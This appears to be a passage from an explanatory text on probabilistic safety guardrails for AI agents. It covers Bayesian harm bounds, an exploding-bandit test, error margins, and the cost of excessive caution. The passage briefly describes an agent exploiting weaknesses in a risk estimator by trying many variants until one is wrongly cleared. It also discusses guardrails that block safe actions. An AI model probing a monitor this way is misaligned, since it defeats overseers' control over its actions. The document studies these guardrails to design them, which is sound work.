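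*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferral may recover less value as an agent's side effects accumulate. In the example where deferring gains 0.40, the gain falls to 0.20 if half of any harm has already happened when the agent asks. Asking early on a rough estimate can therefore be better than waiting for a more accurate one.

### Bounding the probability of harm

The off-switch game requires a belief about value. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) require only the probability of a specified harm, which they try to bound from above. Their guardrail uses several theories of how the world works. Each theory has a posterior weight, based on its prior weight and how well it explains the data, and gives a probability that the proposed action causes harm.

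| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The weighted average is 0.044, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. But if theory B is true, the real probability is 0.30. The cautious guardrail sorts the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the running total, including its own weight. The kept theories act as a credal set, and the guardrail uses the set's upper probability, which is the highest harm probability among them. With $\alpha=0.05$, it keeps A and B, uses 0.30, and blocks the action. With $\alpha=0.01$, it also keeps C, uses 0.95, and blocks the action. With $\alpha=0.1$, it keeps only A and allows the action.

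Let $\pi^*$ be the prior weight of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail's figure is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, which starts at $1/\pi^*$. When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of this inverse never grows. By Ville's inequality, which also supports the e-process stopping rule, the chance that the inverse ever reaches $1/(\delta\pi^*)$ is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true theory's weight stays above $\delta\pi^*$ and therefore above $\alpha$. Since all the weights sum to one, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory.

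The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has positive prior weight, and that the guardrail computes the posterior exactly. The user must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing $\pi^*$. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005. For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler rule that uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, theory B in the example. With enough data, the rule's harm estimate is no longer too low, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

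### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an artificial game. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times and learned about their average rewards from the results. A reward above a fixed level caused an explosion and ended the episode, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. The rewards followed one of 1,024 hidden patterns, few enough that the researchers could track every theory about which pattern was the true one.

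When $\alpha$ was near 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. It rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, though the agent sometimes earned less reward and also exploded more often. At high values of $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. The guarantee therefore applied only at very small values of $\alpha$, where the guardrail blocked almost every action.

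Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10 percent risk per action. Twenty-five actions at that risk have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion. Keeping the risk for the whole episode to 5 percent would require a limit of about 0.2 percent per action.

### What an approximate posterior does to the guarantee

Small errors in the weights can change the cautious estimate greatly. Suppose an approximation gives theories A, B and C weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 instead of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With $\alpha=0.05$, the guardrail drops theory B, and the cautious estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.001. The weighted average falls only from 0.044 to 0.022. The cautious estimate is a maximum, so it can jump when a single theory drops out, whereas the average can't move by more than the total weight that shifts between theories, here 0.05.

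If no weight is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the guarantee holds when $\alpha<\delta\pi^*-\varepsilon$, because the true theory's approximate weight still exceeds $\alpha$. But if $\pi^*$ is 1 percent and $\delta$ is 5 percent, $\delta\pi^*$ is only 0.0005, so an error of 0.001 in the weights would remove the guarantee for every positive $\alpha$.

Sampling has a similar problem. A procedure that draws theories in proportion to their weights needs about 6,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding one with a weight of 0.0005. If it stops after 20 draws, it has a 19 percent chance of missing theory B, which has a weight of 0.08. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem and warn that an agent might learn to exploit weaknesses in the risk estimator. If the estimator wrongly clears 1 percent of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an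 agent that tries 100 such actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

### Margins for approximation error

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a margin that covers this error. Their predictor estimates the posterior probabilities of statements about the world, and separate software uses these estimates to decide whether an answer or action is too risky. They call the predictor disinterested because its training never rewards a prediction for the effects of releasing it.

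Let $P$ be the exact posterior probability of harm, $Q$ the predictor's estimate and $L$ the limit. If $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, then

$$Q<L-\varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad P<L .$$

If the limit is 1 percent and the estimate can be off by up to 0.4 percentage points, the system should act only if the estimate is below 0.6 percent. If the error can reach 1 percentage point, no estimate is low enough for the system to act.

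The paper's guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, so accuracy matters even more for rare harms. Suppose the predictor estimates a probability of harm of 0.002 if the system answers and 0.001 if it doesn't, an increase of 0.69 in the log-odds. If each estimate can be off by 0.0005, the correct increase could be anywhere from 0 to 1.61.

The bound on the error also holds only for most queries. If it fails on 1 percent of queries and 1 percent of queries concern dangerous actions, the predictor could be wrong about every dangerous action. The paper's main theorem doesn't rule this out. It concerns the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to permit a harmful plan, and it doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation.

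Measuring $\varepsilon$ is difficult because the exact posterior is usually unknown. The 2026 paper leaves the measurement to future work and suggests building a separate estimator of the error. Existing methods give only partial answers:

- **Exact solutions.** On a small problem such as the bandit, an evaluator can compute the posterior exactly and compare. The error may be larger on problems too big to solve.
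- **Repeated estimates.** The predictor can average over several sets of possible explanations that a second model proposes. The variation between sets reveals sampling error, but not the effect of an explanation that the second model never proposes.
- **Questions about the posterior.** An evaluator can ask the predictor how likely it is that the exact posterior probability is below 1 percent. Its answer should reflect doubt caused by limited computation, but it comes from the same predictor and may share its errors.
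- **Consistency checks.** Contradictory answers to linked questions set a minimum for the error, and simulation checks can reveal posteriors that are too narrow on average. Neither gives a maximum for a particular action.

A margin based on these checks is therefore only an estimate, and it covers only the gap between $Q$ and $P$. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the exact posterior may underestimate the hazard too.

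### How much caution is worthwhile

The argument for a wide margin is that an unnecessary question usually does little damage, while a missed harm may be irreversible. The objection is that margins block many safe actions. Suppose an action has a value of 1 and the harm has a value of -100, so the limit on the chance of harm is 1 percent. Of 1,000 proposed actions, 990 have a 0.2 percent chance of harm and 10 have a 1.4 percent chance. The estimates are off by up to 0.5 percentage points, with all errors in that range equally likely.

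Without a margin, about one of the ten riskier actions goes ahead, for an expected net loss of 0.4. A margin of 0.5 points stops it but also blocks about 198 of the safer actions, which would have been worth 158 in total. If a person can review and approve these 198 actions, and each review reduces the value by 0.1, the loss falls to about 20, still far more than the 0.4 saved. When errors are bounded and random, the actions that wrongly go ahead are only slightly above the limit, so stopping them prevents little loss.

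Margins are easier to justify if the limit is a strict requirement, or if an agent searches for actions that the estimator wrongly clears. If the agent can try 20 versions of a riskier action, and the estimator's errors are independent, at least one version is cleared 88 percent of the time without the margin, whereas the margin blocks all of them. But a margin sized for typical errors is too small to stop a large one. If the predictor estimates a 0.1 percent chance of harm for an action whose actual chance is 50 percent, only a margin of at least 0.9 percentage points would block it, and that margin would also block most of the safe actions. Keeping less probable theories in the calculation can catch such errors if one of those theories predicts the harm.

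Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that some theories may keep classifying harmless actions as harmful however much data arrives. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behavior, which could reduce how much this caution restricts the agent. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and says that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. For example, if software controlling a pressure vessel blocks every valve movement because each has some risk, the pressure may keep rising. The operator then also has to estimate the harm from waiting, and that estimate has the same kind of approximation error.
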